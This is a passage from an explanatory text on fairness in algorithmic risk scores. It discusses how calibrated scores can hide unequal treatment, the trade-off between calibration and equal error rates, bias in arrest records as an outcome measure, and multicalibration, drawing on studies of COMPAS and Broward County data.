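The constant score has only miscalibration and the other two have only imbalance. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that changing a score without making it more accurate can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other, and that better prediction reduces the total. In their experiments, many methods for making scores fairer mostly exchanged one for the other, and methods that lowered accuracy tended to increase the total. However, the identity adds signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel and the total can be small even when some gaps are large.

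### Hiding unfair treatment behind a calibrated score

Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a bank could use a calibrated score to refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods where defaults are more common. If the bank estimates risk from the neighbourhood alone, its scores are calibrated for both groups. It can then reject nearly all Black applicants, including those it would have accepted had it also considered income and credit history. American banks once did much the same in a practice known as *redlining*, which is now illegal.

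Suppose an agency in the running example flags everyone with a score above 35%. With the three-band score, it flags the high bands, 150 people in group A and 50 in group B. The agency then gives everyone in group A that group's base rate of 40% as a score and keeps the three bands for group B. The scores are still calibrated in both groups, but the agency now flags all 500 people in group A. They include 350 people from the low and middle bands, whose risks are 10% and 30%, and the agency flags nobody with those risks in group B.

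An agency can also ignore information about the group it favours. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes this practice in pretrial decisions. If the agency in the example gave everyone in group B a score of 20%, it would flag nobody in the group, not even the 50 people with a risk of 70%. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) notes that a group may therefore benefit from hiding information about its members.

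The low AUC within group A is a warning sign, but the group's members might really be hard to tell apart. As with grouping loss, an auditor can check this only by using information that the score ignores. The 2017 paper found no evidence that organisations had intentionally left out relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that inexperienced developers can do the same harm by accidentally leaving out an important predictor.

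An agency that sorts people into "low" and "high" risk can also use a lower cut-off for one group than for the other, and each label can still have the same reoffending rate in both groups. Some people in the first group then get the "high" label at risks that would get the "low" label in the second.

### Equalising an error rate by withholding information

Merging people of different risks can also make error rates look fairer. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to build a model that predicts arrests for violent crime, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The base rate was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. With a detention threshold of 25%, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate. They then merged more and more low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave each merged group its average risk. The scores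 moved towards 21%, below the threshold, and the false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57. By then, chance rather than higher risk determined which high-risk Black defendants a court would still detain.

Pleiss and colleagues study this kind of adjustment in general. They show that a score can sometimes stay calibrated in both groups when an agency equalizes only one kind of error, measured by the average score of people with a given outcome. The agency keeps the scores of the group with the larger error and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of the other group with that group's base rate. This makes the other group's scores less accurate, but they stay calibrated because randomly chosen members of a group reoffend at its base rate, apart from chance. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated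 solution has fewer errors, if nobody can improve the original scores.

In the running example, reoffenders have an average three-band score of 50.5% in group A and 37% in group B. The agency cannot raise the average in group B without better information, so to equalise the two it has to lower the average in group A. If it gives half of group A the base rate of 40%, the average for the group's reoffenders falls to 45.3%. Even if it gives everyone in group A the base rate, the average falls only to 40%, still above group B's 37%. The averages for non-reoffenders, 33% in group A and 15.8% in group B, cannot be equalised this way either, because a calibrated score for group B cannot raise the average for its non-reoffenders above 20%.

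Pleiss and colleagues ran into this obstacle with COMPAS. Equalising false positives would have required giving white defendants scores that performed worse than predicting the group's base rate for everyone, so no calibrated solution existed. On income data, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives grew. On heart disease data, they weighted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives. The groups' weighted errors were already nearly equal, and the adjustment did little harm.

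They found their own method unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the worse-off group and would require a court to choose at random whose record to ignore. They recommend improving predictions for the group with more errors by collecting more data or using more informative facts. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that better data would close the gap, because their model's false positive rates differed between the groups even though it predicted about equally well for both. The accounting identity supports both views, because more accurate predictions reduce the total unfairness, but only perfect predictions or equal base rates eliminate it.

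### The case for calibration

These examples show that calibration within groups does not guarantee fair treatment, but its defenders argue that fair treatment requires it. Suppose a rating of 7 meant a 60% risk for one racial group and a 40% risk for another. Kleinberg and colleagues and Pleiss and colleagues both point out that a judge who wanted to predict correctly would then have a reason to consider the defendant's race. If the score is calibrated within each group, race gives no further information about risk once the judge knows the score.

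Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the related rule of estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. Equal error rates usually require different thresholds. In their violent-crime example, the best way to equalise false positive rates replaces the common threshold of 25% with 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. A court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with a higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that, because most victims of violence know their attacker, the harm from releasing high-risk Black defendants would fall mostly on Black communities.

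*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, matching the forecasts. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecasts for her sunny days gave a much higher chance of rain than those for sunny days in B, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Error rates are calculated by grouping people by an outcome that was unknown at the time of the decision, so a difference in error rates need not mean that anyone ignored information.

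This defence is weaker for punishment than for weather forecasts. A false positive harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, even if the score is calibrated. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to be false positives. Chouldechova applied simple sentencing rules, modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the COMPAS data. Under these rules, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same later outcome at almost every level of offence.

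*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore suggests choosing the criterion to suit the decision. It proposes equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads and compares with a single threshold. The agency must also decide how much inequality on the other criteria it will tolerate. A decision rule that aims for equal reliability can still come close to it when the scores have small calibration errors. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) constructs such a rule and proves that if the scores are off by at most 3 points in each group, the groups' PPVs will differ by at most 6 points.

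### When the outcome itself is biased

All these tests compare scores with arrests, which are an incomplete record of crime. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people with no new arrest have therefore committed a new crime. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the gap between the groups' recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the gap between their actual crime rates.

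Suppose that half of each group in the running example commits a new crime, and that police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 40% of those in group B. The records then show base rates of 40% and 20%. Scores equal to these recorded rates are perfectly calibrated for arrests, but they present a difference in policing as a difference in risk. A score of 50% for everybody would be calibrated for crime in both groups and also balanced. The impossibility theorem would not apply, because the two groups have the same base rate of crime.

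To limit this problem, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on policing than arrests for minor drug offences do. They regard the remaining gap between 21% and 12% as evidence of a real difference, which they attribute to past social and economic injustice.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute this and say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. They used causal methods to estimate racial bias in the COMPAS data and found that common models such as logistic regression amplified it. They argue that the usual estimates of how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints are misleading, because they count a prediction as wrong whenever it disagrees with a biased record. A constraint that equalises the groups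 may make the scores less accurate at predicting arrests but bring them closer to actual crime.

That is possible, but nobody can confirm it from the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that there are figures on arrests but no reliable figures on who commits crimes. Without those, nobody can measure how far a constraint should move the scores, and a constraint that is too strong would introduce a new error.

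### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger form of calibration to prevent unfair treatment like redlining. For example, an algorithm could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its scores would be calibrated for the community but would harm the members who would repay. A score is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated in every one of them. The groups can overlap, and they need not involve race or sex. The collection might contain every group defined by up to four facts, such as "women under 25 with no convictions who have a job".

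To build such a score, a program searches the collection for a group and a score value at which the prediction is off by more than a chosen tolerance. It changes the prediction for those people to their observed rate, then searches again. The constant score of 30% is 10 points too low for group A, so the program raises that group to 40%. This lowers the Brier score by the share of people affected times the squared error, 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Lowering group B to 20% reduces the Brier score by another 0.005, to 0.200, as in the earlier table. If the collection also contains the bands, the program continues until it reaches the three-band score.

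The search has to stop because every correction lowers the Brier score. If each correction affects at least 1% of people and moves their scores by at least 5 points, it lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000025, so a program that starts from the constant score can make at most 8,400 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an analyst can make any existing score multicalibrated without making it less accurate. Gopalan and Hu add that if the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated score is also good at minimising losses in general, which an ordinary calibrated score need not be.

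Multicalibration would expose the agency that gave everyone in group A 40% if the collection included the 50 low-band members of group A as a group, because they reoffend at 10%. The agency could not ignore a fact and still pass the test if the collection included groups defined by that fact.

The agency can still ignore facts that it never records or doesn't use to define groups. A bank that knows only each applicant's neighbourhood can have scores that are multicalibrated for every group it can define, and still reject creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods. An auditor would have to insist on better data as well as better calibration.

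The number of groups also limits what a program can check. With ten yes-or-no facts, an analyst can define 59,049 groups by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or accepting either answer on each. Most of them would be nearly empty in a sample of 1,000 people, so the program faces the same shortage of data as an analyst who aims for strong calibration. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, the guarantee covers only groups that someone specified in advance or that the search selected. People with an unusual combination of characteristics may not belong to any of these groups.

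Multicalibration also doesn't resolve the two disputes about outcomes. A score that is multicalibrated for arrests reproduces any bias in the arrests, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that they address only the bias that arises when a program analyses the data. Multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates either. The three-band score is calibrated in every band of both groups, but its false positive rate in group A is four times that in group B.
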